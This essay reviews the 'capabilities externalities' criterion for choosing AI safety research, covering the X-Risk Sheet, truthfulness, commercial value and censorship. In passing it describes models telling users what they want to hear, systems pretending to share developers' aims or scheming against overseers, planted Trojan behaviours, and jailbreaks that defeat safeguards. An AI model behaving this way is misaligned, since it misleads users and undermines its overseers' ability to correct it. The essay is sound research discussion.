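# Capabilities externalities as a criterion for choosing AI safety research problems

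## What the criterion asks and the reasoning behind it

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. The field has more open problems than people to work on them, so researchers need a way to choose. One proposal, the capabilities-externality test, is that a project should improve some measure of safety while adding little or nothing to AI systems' general capabilities. Its proponents worry that safety research may otherwise speed up the development of the systems whose dangers it addresses.

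A program that sorts photographs into categories will meet some unlike any in its training data, and its operators would like a warning when that happens. Researchers call this task anomaly detection. One team leaves the program as it is and finds a better way to tell from its outputs when a photograph is unfamiliar. Another team trains a larger model on more data, which sorts photographs more accurately and also notices the unfamiliar ones more often. Even if both teams report the same improvement at spotting unfamiliar photographs, under the criterion the first team has done safety research, while the second has mostly built a more capable model that somebody would probably have built anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note in *Safetywashing* that holding the model constant, as the first team does, is a common norm in anomaly detection research.

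A research agenda is a published statement of which problems a group or field should work on, and why. A safety metric is a number that stands in for a safety goal, such as the share of unfamiliar photographs a detector catches. General capabilities are abilities that help an AI system across many tasks, such as prediction, reasoning and planning. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), a textbook from the Center for AI Safety, gives the example of language models, which get better at answering questions and completing computer code as they get better at predicting the next fragment of a text. In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. By analogy, a capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that is a side effect of safety research. Timelines are estimates of how long it will take to build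 very powerful AI, and much of the worry about externalities is that they could shorten that time.

### From technology policy to machine learning

The idea is older than today's AI systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that bans on dangerous technologies are weak. Somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanomachines could be fatal. Bostrom thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop and in what order they arrive. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. In biotechnology, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons. A development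 that helps attack and defence equally is, with some exceptions, neutral for security.

Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point regardless, and that once it existed it could help against other threats, whereas getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. So the 2002 principle does not by itself imply that AI capabilities should be held back. His 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage quoted in an online explainer of *differential technological development*, emphasizes the relative speed at which different technologies are developed.

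Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon applied this thinking to AI as part of a broader idea, *differential intellectual progress*. They proposed that progress on the philosophical, scientific and technical problems of AI safety should outpace progress on AI capability, so that people build safe superhuman systems before ones that may be unsafe.

The criterion took shape within machine learning over the following years. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out a research agenda with four areas: robustness to attacks and rare events, monitoring, alignment of systems with human values, and the use of machine learning against surrounding risks such as cyberattacks. They concentrated on problems where greater capabilities could be expected to reduce safety, or that would otherwise get harder within the decade. They also scored each problem for importance,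 neglectedness and tractability. Anomaly detection got top marks for importance and tractability. Adversarial robustness, a model's ability to withstand deliberately misleading inputs, got the lowest mark for neglectedness. They did not score how work on a problem might affect general capabilities.

That agenda addressed an academic audience. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained that it did not cover existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss) in full, because many of those readers would not have welcomed the subject. They revisited the same areas with that risk in mind in a series of posts on an approach they called Pragmatic AI Safety. The approach had a general policy of keeping capabilities externalities low, partly because of the field's size, since a habit of advancing capabilities in the name of safety gets riskier as more people adopt it.

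In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned the policy into something a paper's readers could check. They compared a starting model, Model A, with two others. Model B scores higher than A on a safety metric but no higher on general capabilities, while Model C scores higher on both. In the example above, the detector team produced a Model B, and the team with the larger network produced a Model C. Extra capability can help or harm safety, so Model C's overall effect is less clear than Model B's, even when their safety scores match. Hendrycks and Mazeika asked researchers to measure effects on both safety and general capabilities, and supplied a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, for assessing a paper's bearing on existential risk.

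The textbook explicitly tied the rule to differential technological development. In it, Hendrycks also claimed that scaling, which means making models larger and training them on more data, does not remove adversarial attacks, hidden "Trojan" behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model, or the danger of a system that pretends to share its developers' aims. If scaling did remove all such risks, there would be no need for separate safety research. The book's main example of an externality is learning from human feedback, which began as safety work and made language models more capable.

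Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote all of these works from 2021 onward, including *Safetywashing*. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the criterion is right, and the case for it has to rest on its premises.

### The argument

Put in order, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Greater general intelligence can make AI systems safer or more dangerous.
2. Research on general capabilities is already crowded, and research on safety is not.
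3. Time before the arrival of very powerful AI is valuable, because safety researchers can use it.
4. So safety researchers add most where capability gains would not deliver the result anyway, provided that their work does not bring powerful AI closer.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a system with a better model of the world is less likely to cause accidents it did not foresee, and is also more effective at its task. A system that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible steps, and it can also accomplish more difficult goals. They compare this with people, who can be quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call capabilities good or bad in themselves, and they expect humanity to need them eventually. So far, the premise shows only that a researcher cannot count a capability gain as a safety gain without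 further evidence.

Their second premise is that advancing general capabilities is "obviously not neglected". For a rough sense of proportion, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the pace of AI development, sets its baseline at 50 per cent of computing power for capability research and 5 per cent for safety research. These figures are assumptions, not measurements. Crowding matters because it lowers marginal returns. When thousands of people are already looking for a result, one more person changes little, since somebody else would soon have found it.

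The argument depends more on the third premise, which has less support. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the basic mechanism. When developers race, AI systems spend less time at each level of capability, so researchers have less time to make safety progress before the next level arrives. This lowers the expected amount of safety progress at every level. Safety may also advance more slowly than capability even when AI helps with the research, because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests, safety is harder to measure and may therefore be harder to accelerate.

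Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models that risk as a monthly hazard, the chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI in a given month if they have not lost it already. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. If we assume, purely for illustration, that earlier safety research had halved the monthly hazard, the probability would be about 6 per cent. Since knowledge persists, the same research would also keep reducing the hazard from later, stronger models. The value of a month may also change over time. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues that current models make safety research far more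 productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, a month gained late, with strong models to experiment on, could be worth several gained early.

### Harm and redundancy

The conclusion combines two pieces of advice with different justifications. The first is to avoid harm by not speeding up the arrival of powerful AI. The second is to avoid redundancy by not spending scarce safety effort on problems that larger models will solve anyway.

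Ren and colleagues state the advice about redundancy most clearly, calling it a bitter lesson for safety research. They borrow the phrase from a general observation about AI that, as computing power becomes more abundant, methods that exploit more of it overtake methods tuned for a fixed amount. They argue that if a safety property reliably improves as models grow, safety researchers may do better to work instead on problems that will persist or get worse. They expect the list of such problems to change over time. For example, if a widely used technique made robustness improve with scale, robustness researchers could move to other problems.

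A project can fail on one ground and pass on the other. Suppose a team spends a year writing special-purpose filters for an error that the next generation of models will not make. The team has wasted most of its effort, but it has not brought powerful AI any nearer, so only the redundancy argument counts against the project. In an example from the textbook, developers train a model to consult external databases so that it gives out less incorrect information. This work is not obviously redundant, because a model does not gain a database connection just by getting larger. But the work may also give the model more knowledge or enable it to reason over longer stretches, in which case the harm argument counts against it.

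The two arguments also depend on different assumptions. The harm argument assumes that acceleration is bad on balance and that the safety team's contribution to it is more than trivial. Someone who still holds Bostrom's 2002 view that superintelligence should come early has little reason to fear acceleration, but can object to wasted effort. The redundancy argument, unlike the harm argument, requires a forecast of what scaling will fix and when, because a flaw that will disappear in three years can do damage until then.

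That last requirement is in some tension with the premise about crowding. If capabilities research is so crowded that one more researcher barely matters, then a safety team's accidental contribution should barely matter either. Defenders of the harm argument can reply that safety researchers look where the crowd does not, and may find something it would have found only much later. This reply seems sound, but it makes the harm argument strong for unusual ideas and fairly weak for routine ones. Crowding helps the criterion's supporters more directly when critics object that some safety problems need stronger models to study. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build those models, and meanwhile work on the many neglected problems that do not need them.

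### A weaker and a stricter rule

Hendrycks and Mazeika propose two versions of the criterion. The weaker version requires a project to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, so that safety rises more than it would have by default. Researchers call this differential progress. The stricter version, which they suggest to more cautious researchers, requires the project to leave general capabilities roughly unchanged.

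A hypothetical example shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose that, across existing models, each extra point on a capability score tends to come with one extra point on a safety score. Method P adds ten points of safety and four of capability. The trend would predict only four points of safety from that capability gain, so P is six points ahead of it. P therefore meets the weaker standard, but it fails the stricter one because it also adds capability. Method Q adds two points of safety and no capability, so it meets both standards but is only two points ahead of the trend. A researcher who wants the safest possible system at any given level of capability should prefer P, while one who mainly fears accelerating capabilities should prefer Q.

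The redundancy argument justifies only the weaker form, since P delivers safety that growth would not have delivered. The stricter form also requires the harm argument, whose premises about time and the influence of a single team are more contestable. The textbook conflates the two forms by telling safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities and then describing the aim as differential improvement, which P would achieve.

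Neither form of the criterion requires researchers to make AI systems less capable or to oppose people who make them more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it is counterproductive to frame the matter as safety against capabilities, and they want safety and capabilities researchers to collaborate, much as security engineers work with other software engineers. They also discuss the objection, which applies even to Method Q, that progress on safety might give companies a false sense of security and lead them to release their systems earlier. In 2022 they saw this mainly as a future danger, since many companies did not yet have a safety research team. A researcher who checked only the model's capability score would miss this effect, because releasing a model earlier doesn't change its score.

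## Deciding what counts as a general capability

Both versions of the criterion compare a project's effect on safety with its effect on general capabilities, so anyone applying them has to decide which improvements count as safety and which count as general capabilities. A broad description will not settle this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a technical research agenda, covers work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". An assistant that makes fewer factual mistakes is both, so two people who accept this description can still disagree about whether reducing those mistakes is safety research.

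### A list of general capabilities

In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside give a list of general capabilities. It includes prediction, classification, generation, data compression, state estimation (working out the condition of something from incomplete observations), reasoning, planning, research, optimization and sequential decision making. It also includes efficiency, scalability, supervised and self-supervised learning, recursive self-improvement, open-ended goals, internet access, helpfulness, informativeness and the execution of clear instructions. They leave out specialized applications such as climate modelling, presumably because improving a model's rainfall forecasts does not improve its ability to write code.

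Hendrycks and Mazeika give a shorter definition: accuracy on typical tasks, decision making in typical environments, and reasoning on typical problems. They specify "typical" because of the no free lunch theorem, which says that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so no system can be general across all of them.

The longer list mixes different kinds of things. Reasoning is an ability, self-supervised learning is a training method, and internet access is a choice made by whoever sets the system up. Hendrycks later said that they are all useful for almost any goal and all improve intelligence. That description fits reasoning better than internet access, which lets a model do more without making it more intelligent. The list therefore works better as a set of examples than as a definition, and borderline cases still need judgement.

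Helpfulness and following instructions are the most contentious entries, because many researchers call these things alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three ideals that go by that name. Task reliability means doing what developers or users want. Social judiciousness means not creating or worsening harmful trends in society. Takeover avoidance means not pursuing undesirable effects in the world, above all by escaping human control. Under task reliability, alignment and capability nearly coincide. *Alignment and capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a system that people want to win. If it wins more, it is both more capable and better aligned with their intentions.

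Hendrycks and Woodside avoid this collapse by counting competence at carrying out requests as a capability, whatever its developers call it. Much of what AI companies describe as alignment work makes assistants more helpful, so under this list it counts by default as capabilities work.

### Intellectual and moral virtues

The list is based on the contrast between cleverness and good character, or what philosophers call intellectual and moral virtues. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Aristotle and Hume for this distinction, along with Stuart Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. General capabilities correspond to the intellectual virtues, so on this view safety researchers should work on other traits, for example by making models more honest or less inclined to seek power.

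The distinction between moral and intellectual virtue shows that a system could have one without the other, but not that a training method can improve one without changing the other. Aristotle thought that full moral virtue required practical wisdom, which he classed as an intellectual virtue. A well-meaning nurse who misreads the dosage, for example, still harms the patient.

The distinction also doesn't explain all of the work that Hendrycks counts as safety. Noticing that a photograph is unfamiliar is clearly an intellectual skill, but anomaly detection qualifies as safety because researchers can improve it without improving the model in general. Hendrycks accepts that experimental results should inform what counts as safety, so the classification of a research area can change even though the virtues stay the same. In image recognition, he treats accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection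 of labelled photographs, as the main measure of general capability because it correlates strongly with performance on many other tasks. Work on adversarial robustness has tended to lower that accuracy. If it became the best way to raise accuracy, Hendrycks says, many capabilities researchers would take it up and safety researchers should work on something else.

### Taking truthfulness apart

Hendrycks and Woodside argue that truthfulness combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and that only calibration and honesty belong to safety, although many people would call truthfulness itself a safety goal. A model that gets 60 out of 100 questions right but claims 90 per cent confidence in every answer is poorly calibrated.

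Accuracy means having correct beliefs about the world. If developers train a model on more data and it answers more questions correctly, it becomes more truthful, but it also gains knowledge it can use in many other tasks, so this work fails the capabilities externalities test. Hendrycks and Woodside add that a model that sought the truth as hard as possible would be a general research machine, and that people would probably use it for capabilities research.

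Calibration means expressing the right amount of confidence. The developers could leave all 100 answers unchanged and train the model to attach 90 per cent confidence to 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 30 per cent to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Users would then know which half to check. The model would still get 60 right, so its capability by this measure would not change and the training would pass the criterion.

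A model is honest if it reports its beliefs as it represents them internally. Suppose that in ten of its 40 wrong answers, the model represents the correct answer internally but tells users what they seem to want to hear. Training it to stop doing this adds no knowledge, so the work passes Hendrycks and Woodside's test. But the number of correct answers rises from 60 to 70, so a researcher who measured capability by that number would record a gain. Whether this counts as a gain in capability depends on whether capability means what a model knows or what people can get out of it. In *Defining alignment research*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) gives a reason to take the second meaning seriously. He expects that techniques for drawing out a model's hidden knowledge may help AI systems use it, such as the knowledge of protein folding inside the biology model AlphaFold.

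How a researcher judges work on accuracy also depends on which dangers they have in mind. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms from incompetence, as when a chatbot repeats misinformation, from harms from misdirected competence, as when a system schemes against the people overseeing it. A researcher worried about misinformation will welcome any method that makes a model invent fewer facts, but one worried about a takeover may object to the same method because it makes the model more competent, unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Nobody knows how often this conflict arises in practice, and Jha and colleagues propose measuring whether methods that reduce invented facts also increase the abilities a model would need for scheming. Hendrycks and Woodside's treatment of accuracy makes most sense for someone worried about a takeover, whereas for a hospital choosing a diagnostic tool, accuracy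 may be the most important safety property.

### Commercial value

Paul Christiano, whose early work on human feedback helped start that line of research, challenged the boundary in an online exchange with Hendrycks. He pointed out that unreliability keeps companies from using machine learning in many applications, so robustness research that makes practical systems more reliable also makes AI products more valuable, and in that sense has a capabilities externality. He disagreed more strongly with the claim that honesty research has no such externality, because confident false statements were then a major obstacle to deployment at companies such as Google. He also thought that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, often has an effect on capabilities well above zero.

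Christiano did not want researchers to give up these subjects. He thinks safety research as a whole speeds up AI progress very little, and complained that people were using "capabilities" loosely for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. Given his examples, defenders of the test need to say what else the word could mean.

Hendrycks replied that he does not equate general capabilities with value. He and Woodside had already conceded that safety progress can hasten deployment, but they judged this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. Hendrycks also argued that general capabilities are measurable and a dominant factor in AI development, whereas a rule against every possible side effect would exclude too much. Critics could use such a rule to argue for cutting funding for safety work, since the work might create a false sense of security,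 or to object to public discussion of existential risk, since it draws attention and perhaps investment to AI. He could not name a leading model whose accuracy had improved because of interpretability.

The two definitions give very different results. If capability means commercial value, the calibrated model in the example fails, because its owner can send the 50 doubtful answers to a human expert and sell a service that nobody would have bought before. Almost any method that fixes a fault in existing systems fails for the same reason. The research that passes is mostly work that nobody would pay for yet, such as abstract theory or the study of faults that only future systems will have. A better climate model also fails because it has customers, although it probably does little to bring powerful AI closer. Under Hendrycks's definition, calibration and most robustness research pass, while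 a general gain in accuracy fails even if no customer notices it.

Hendrycks's definition is more useful for choosing between projects, since a test that nearly every practical project fails cannot help anyone choose. But his reply does not fully answer Christiano's point. People worry about externalities because of timelines, and a project that passes Hendrycks's test, because it does not raise the model's general abilities, may still make the model easier to sell. That revenue can shorten timelines by paying for larger models. Neither Hendrycks nor Christiano offered a measurement of this effect. The fact that general capabilities can be measured is a good reason to measure them, but it is not evidence that the unmeasured effects are small.

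### Drawing the line elsewhere

Ngo prefers not to sort research by its effects. He regards alignment and capability as properties of AI systems, and gives three reasons why the labels fit research poorly. First, good ideas have uses that nobody planned, as when Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles governing all life. In AI, methods that help people supervise work they cannot easily check can both catch misbehaviour and produce better training data. Second, researchers disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about which threats are likely. Third, most machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance in a narrow domain. Ngo calls this applications research, and it is similar to the climate modelling that Hendrycks and Woodside exclude. Counts of capabilities researchers that include people doing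 applications research can exaggerate how crowded the field is.

Ngo classifies research by how researchers work rather than by its effects. He asks whether they are trying to improve a model's average performance or prevent its worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may appear mainly when the model predicts that it won't be detected. He also asks whether they study behaviour alone or the cognition that produces it. These two questions form a grid. Scaling, his central example of capabilities research, is in one corner, as engineering for average performance. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they reason, is in the opposite corner. Ngo places learning from human feedback in between, as engineering for fairly bad cases, and admits that such placements are subjective.

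*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also emphasizes the worst case, contrasting showing what a system can do with showing what nobody can make it do. If a system passes 99.9 per cent of the cases in a benchmark, the 0.1 per cent it fails are more informative, because a claim of safety has to rule out such failures. A reviewer of Ngo's post would replace the contrast between average and worst cases with one between fragile and robust methods. Fragile methods are good enough when users can tolerate a failure and patch the system afterwards, and robust ones are necessary when they cannot.

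Ngo's scheme and the capabilities test agree only about some work. Adversarial robustness does well on both, at least on Ngo's worst-case axis. Calibration passes the capabilities test, but calibrating a model on ordinary questions improves its average behaviour, which Ngo would not prioritise. Agent foundations is as close to pure alignment research as anything in his grid, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for such work, kept some of it secret for fear that it would advance capabilities. So research with a worst-case focus can still have capabilities externalities. Ngo's scheme helps identify what safety researchers are likely to contribute that others will not, and it is more relevant to the redundancy argument than to the harm argument.

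Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, also focuses on effects but looks further ahead. Steiner imagines AI development as a game played on a tree of technologies, in which each discovery makes others easier to reach. Some branches end in safe superintelligent AI and others in unsafe superintelligent AI, and the aim is for humanity to reach a safe one first. Other players want profit, knowledge or simply the nearest superintelligence. Whether a discovery is good therefore depends on what it leads to and on what these players will do with it.

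Steiner calls research "dual-use" if it is an important step towards both good and bad future technologies. A method could be such a step without improving today's capability scores. The term is also commonly applied to a technology that can itself be used for good or bad ends, as nuclear technology can be used for power stations or bombs. AI safety researchers often apply it to work that advances both alignment and capabilities as currently measured.

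Steiner also distinguishes two ways this happens. Research that directly shapes what an AI tries to do is inherently dual-use, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do what they intend. He finds this somewhat reassuring, since the method is useful to others roughly to the extent that it works as alignment. Other research is only a means to alignment. A team may want robustness to unusual inputs as one part of a larger safety plan, and somebody else can use the result without the rest of the plan to build a system that performs well in new domains. Steiner worries less about safety research that makes existing products 5 per cent better than about research that makes an entirely new capability possible. On this view, Christiano's commercial examples are mostly tolerable, and the danger comes from a smaller number of discoveries that enable new capabilities.

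He also gives rough numbers to support the reply that crowding is a weak defense for work on unusual ideas. He estimates that about 300,000 people work on AI, but counts only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning at the 2022 meeting of ICML, a major machine learning conference. One good paper is then a fiftieth of the subfield's output there that year. Since safety researchers choose versions of the problem that matter for very powerful AI, he guesses that the real crowd is equivalent to about ten.

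The weakness of the tree model is that nobody knows what the whole tree looks like. Steiner recommends imagining who else would want a result and what they would do with it, but acknowledges that uncertainty forces researchers to rely on rules that use readily available information. The capabilities test is one such rule. It makes sense to use it for ordinary projects and save Steiner's kind of forecasting for ideas that look like they could open a new branch.

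### Censorship, a harm outside the test

All of these proposals concern the arrival of powerful or uncontrolled AI. A safety method can also do harm by working as intended for the wrong people. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it. An obedient AI can help a user build an unsafe one, and a truthful AI can answer the user's questions while they build it.

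Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, apply this reasoning to censorship and manipulation. They observe that alignment techniques make a model conform to somebody's intentions, whether or not those intentions are good. They count a use as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as freedom of expression, or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision. The paper won an Outstanding Position Paper Award at ICML, according to LMU Munich's *ICML 2026* (2026).

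They find examples at every stage of a model's production. Before training, Chinese companies filter out material that conflicts with "core socialist values". Developers then train the model to refuse certain requests. China's internet regulator reportedly requires a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must decline to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Once a model is in use, its operator can screen what it writes. Journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners have similar powers. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's model Grok, and the changes that followed apparently came from its system prompt, the hidden instructions that an operator gives a model.

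Suppose a team finds a way to make a model refuse chosen requests more reliably, with no change in its capability scores. The result is a Model B, the pattern that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. One developer might use the method to block instructions for making bombs, and another to block questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Robustness research raises the same difficulty. Ball and Hackemann note that users can often get round a model's training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, and that some people may value jailbreaks as insurance for their freedom. A defence against jailbreaks can remove that insurance while passing the strictest form of the capabilities test.

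These cases show that censors use the same kinds of method as safety researchers, but not how much recent alignment research has helped them. Keyword filters are old, and changing a system prompt takes almost no expertise. Governments can also ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Their argument is stronger about the future, since a more precise classifier will find forbidden opinions as readily as dangerous instructions. They still oppose stopping alignment research, because criminals would find unprotected models easier to misuse and because failures will matter more as AI systems act with less supervision. Instead they call for competition between models, outside audits and new benchmarks that measure which information a model suppresses. Existing benchmarks of this kind mostly cover narrow subjects, such as Chinese censorship or the treatment of historical figures.

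## Checking a proposed project before and after the experiments

Researchers can apply the criterion twice. Before a project starts, they have only a plan, so they can do little more than ask how its success would affect general capabilities. Once they have results, they can compare scores.

### The questions in the X-Risk Sheet

Authors append the X-Risk Sheet to a finished paper, but its questions require no data, so a team can also answer them while planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave it 15 items. Eight concern how the work might reduce existential risk, six concern the balance between safety and general capabilities, and one is for doubts and clarifications. They also filled in five example sheets, including one for outlier exposure, a method they had helped develop. It trains an anomaly detector on a wide variety of anomalous inputs so that it gets better at detecting new kinds of anomalies.

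Two of the six balance items call for written answers. Under "Overview", authors explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities. The answer for outlier exposure is that it involves no fundamentally new machine learning technique, and that spotting anomalies does little for a model's other abilities. Under "Red Teaming", authors describe a way in which the work could hasten general capabilities or existential risk. The sheet for outlier exposure mentions active learning, in which people label the examples a model is least sure of, so that it learns from fewer labels. A model that is better at recognizing unfamiliar examples might choose more useful ones to label.

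The remaining four items have boxes, and a tick is some evidence against the project, though not decisive evidence:

- General Tasks: the work advances a task that capabilities researchers already study.
- General Goals: the work helps with something on the long list of general capabilities from the Pragmatic AI Safety posts.
- Correlation with General Aptitude: among humans, general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts the skill in question.
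- Safety via Capabilities: safety improves along with, or because of, an advance in capabilities or in the study of AI.

The item on aptitude uses people as the only available example of general intelligence. It is probably the least reliable of the four, because a skill that is part of general ability in people can be separate from it in machines. People who are good at mental arithmetic tend to be good at other intellectual tasks, but a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic.

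The sheet's "Competitive Pressures" item covers the opposite fault. Authors tick it if their method greatly reduces capability or economic value, since competing companies will probably drop such a method unless regulation requires it. The "Problem Difficulty" item is closer to the redundancy argument. Authors consider whether any practical system could ever do much better than humans at the task. If none could, a future human-level AI might make their work obsolete.

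### Three completed sheets

*Representation Engineering* (2023), which Hendrycks co-wrote, presents a way to read and alter what a language model represents internally. The researchers give the model pairs of texts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one, and record its internal activity for each. They find the direction in which the activity differs most between the two texts in a pair. They read the model by measuring how far its activity on a new text lies along that direction, and control it by pushing its activity along the direction while it generates text.

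In their X-Risk Sheet, the researchers argue that the work does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way" because the underlying model stays fixed and they only nudge its behaviour. Under "Red Teaming", they say the work might make people worry less about deceptive AI, which could lead developers or countries to race harder. They leave the boxes for aptitude and for safety via capabilities empty.

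The experiments in the same paper complicate this answer. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, three sizes of the model LLaMA-2-Chat averaged 32.3 per cent under standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. The average rose to as much as 60.7 per cent when the researchers instead read the answer off the model's internal representation of truth. Their method also beat few-shot prompting, in which the prompt includes some solved examples, on five ordinary question-answering datasets that test things like science knowledge and reading comprehension. The researchers attribute much of the gap on TruthfulQA to dishonesty. If capability includes what people can get out of a model as well as the knowledge stored in it, they had found a way to raise capability without changing the model, and this was an obvious candidate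 for the red-teaming item.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were much more open about a possible externality. They study learning from human feedback, in which people, whom they call teachers, compare pairs of behaviours and a model learns to predict which behaviour people prefer. Teachers know more about some things than others, and existing algorithms ignored this. In the standard model of a teacher's choice, the probability of preferring behaviour 1 to behaviour 2 is

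P = e^(βr₁) / (e^(βr₁) + e^(βr₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true values of the two behaviours and β is the teacher's reliability. If behaviour 1 is better by one unit, a teacher with β = 0 chooses it half the time, one with β = 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and one with β = 3 about 95 per cent. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let β depend on both the teacher and the comparison.

A leading algorithm was tested with four simulated teachers. On a task in which a simulated body learns to walk, it earned an average reward of 259 when it picked teachers at random and 890 when it always consulted the teacher with the most expertise on the comparison. For balancing a pole on a cart, the averages were 396 and 756. Each average covers only five runs, and with real people an algorithm would not know in advance whom to consult.

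Daniels-Koch and Freedman wrote out answers to every item instead of ticking boxes. They hope to make learning from human feedback more capable because it could help AI systems with tasks whose goals are hard to specify, including alignment research. They fear that AI will otherwise get better mainly at things that are easy to measure, such as collecting clicks. They concede that the technique had already produced large capability gains in language models, that further gains could hasten existential risk, and that easier training might give more people with bad intentions access to advanced AI. They refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing case, and point out that the details of their paper matter less than one's view of human feedback research as a whole. They expect the work to do more good than harm but are unsure, so a funder can read a careful and candid sheet and still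 not know whether to support the project.

*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (Hou and Green, 2023) involved no model or experiment. Hou and Green argue that AI must fit human values at the individual, organizational, national and global levels, and they apply this idea to social media moderation. In their sheet, they say that the paper speeds up AI capabilities only in the way any comprehensive model of society might, by helping people think about how technology fits into society. They add that bad actors could use the framework to create misalignment between the levels. Yet they ticked "Safety via Capabilities", which the *Representation Engineering* team left unticked.

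A reviewer who counted ticks would wrongly conclude that a philosophical framework advances capabilities more than a technique for extracting correct answers. Hou and Green may have ticked the box because its wording includes advancing "the study of AI", which almost every paper on AI does. They may also have left it ticked by mistake, because the boxes in Hendrycks and Mazeika's template are already ticked and authors have to clear them. The written answers are much more useful, particularly when they name a specific way the work could spread.

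### Rating a list of problems

Someone choosing or funding a field of research needs to judge whole problems before any paper exists. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a post in the Pragmatic AI Safety series, Hendrycks and a co-author assess 12 problems. They score each one for importance, neglectedness and tractability, then discuss in words how much progress in general capabilities would help with the problem (the redundancy argument) and how much progress on the problem would help general capabilities (the harm argument).

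Power-averseness, which means training models not to acquire more power than a task needs, does well on both. Seeking power becomes a more effective strategy for models as they get more capable, so general progress probably makes the problem worse. Solving it would take options away from a model and so tend to reduce its general capabilities. Hendrycks and his co-author gave the problem top marks for importance and for neglectedness, since only a handful of people were working on it. But they expect competition to work against its adoption, because a model that avoids power is worth less to a company and much less to an army.

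Their entry on machine learning for better decisions by political leaders is more doubtful. One project is to train models to forecast geopolitical events, which might prevent a rash decision in a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis. They expect most of this work to be engineering that does not change the underlying models. But they label the area tentative and say that people should discourage the research if it starts to contribute to general capabilities. They also list the objection that prediction is the essence of intelligence. The project gets conflicting results on the sheet. It would pass the item on aptitude, because forecasting skill is not strongly related to IQ, according to Hendrycks, but prediction is the first entry on the list of general goals.

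The post is often most helpful for choosing how to approach a problem. For example, researchers who want AI systems to cooperate could train them to play cooperative games better, but this may also make them better at games and planning in general. Trying to give them a disposition to help strangers carries less of that risk. A single rating for "robustness" would hide a similar difference within adversarial robustness. Hardly any method for image models improves ordinary accuracy, but adversarial examples written by humans do seem to improve the general capabilities of text models.

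The list cannot show that the criterion separates good problems from bad ones, because it includes only problems whose externalities seemed avoidable. Its ratings also go out of date. The post describes transparency research as having no impact on capabilities. It warns that lie detection, in honesty research, could uncover a model's hidden knowledge and so bring out more advanced functions, and it suggests avoiding this by working with the model's concept of truth rather than querying its knowledge. *Representation Engineering* later worked with a model's concept of truth and still got more correct answers out of it. Hendrycks had therefore described the relevant externality in advance, but it was missing from the sheet of a paper he co-wrote.

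### The limits of self-assessment

Using such sheets seems to have remained voluntary. The clearest institutional support came from a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Its organisers announced in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* that they would award $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk from AI. An entry had to engage with existing arguments about the risk or strategies for reducing it. Such a prize gives authors a reason to write an analysis, but it probably rewards a persuasive account of the benefits more than an admission of side effects. A grant condition or a conference rule would also apply to authors who have no interest in existential risk, though many of them might fill in the form without much thought.

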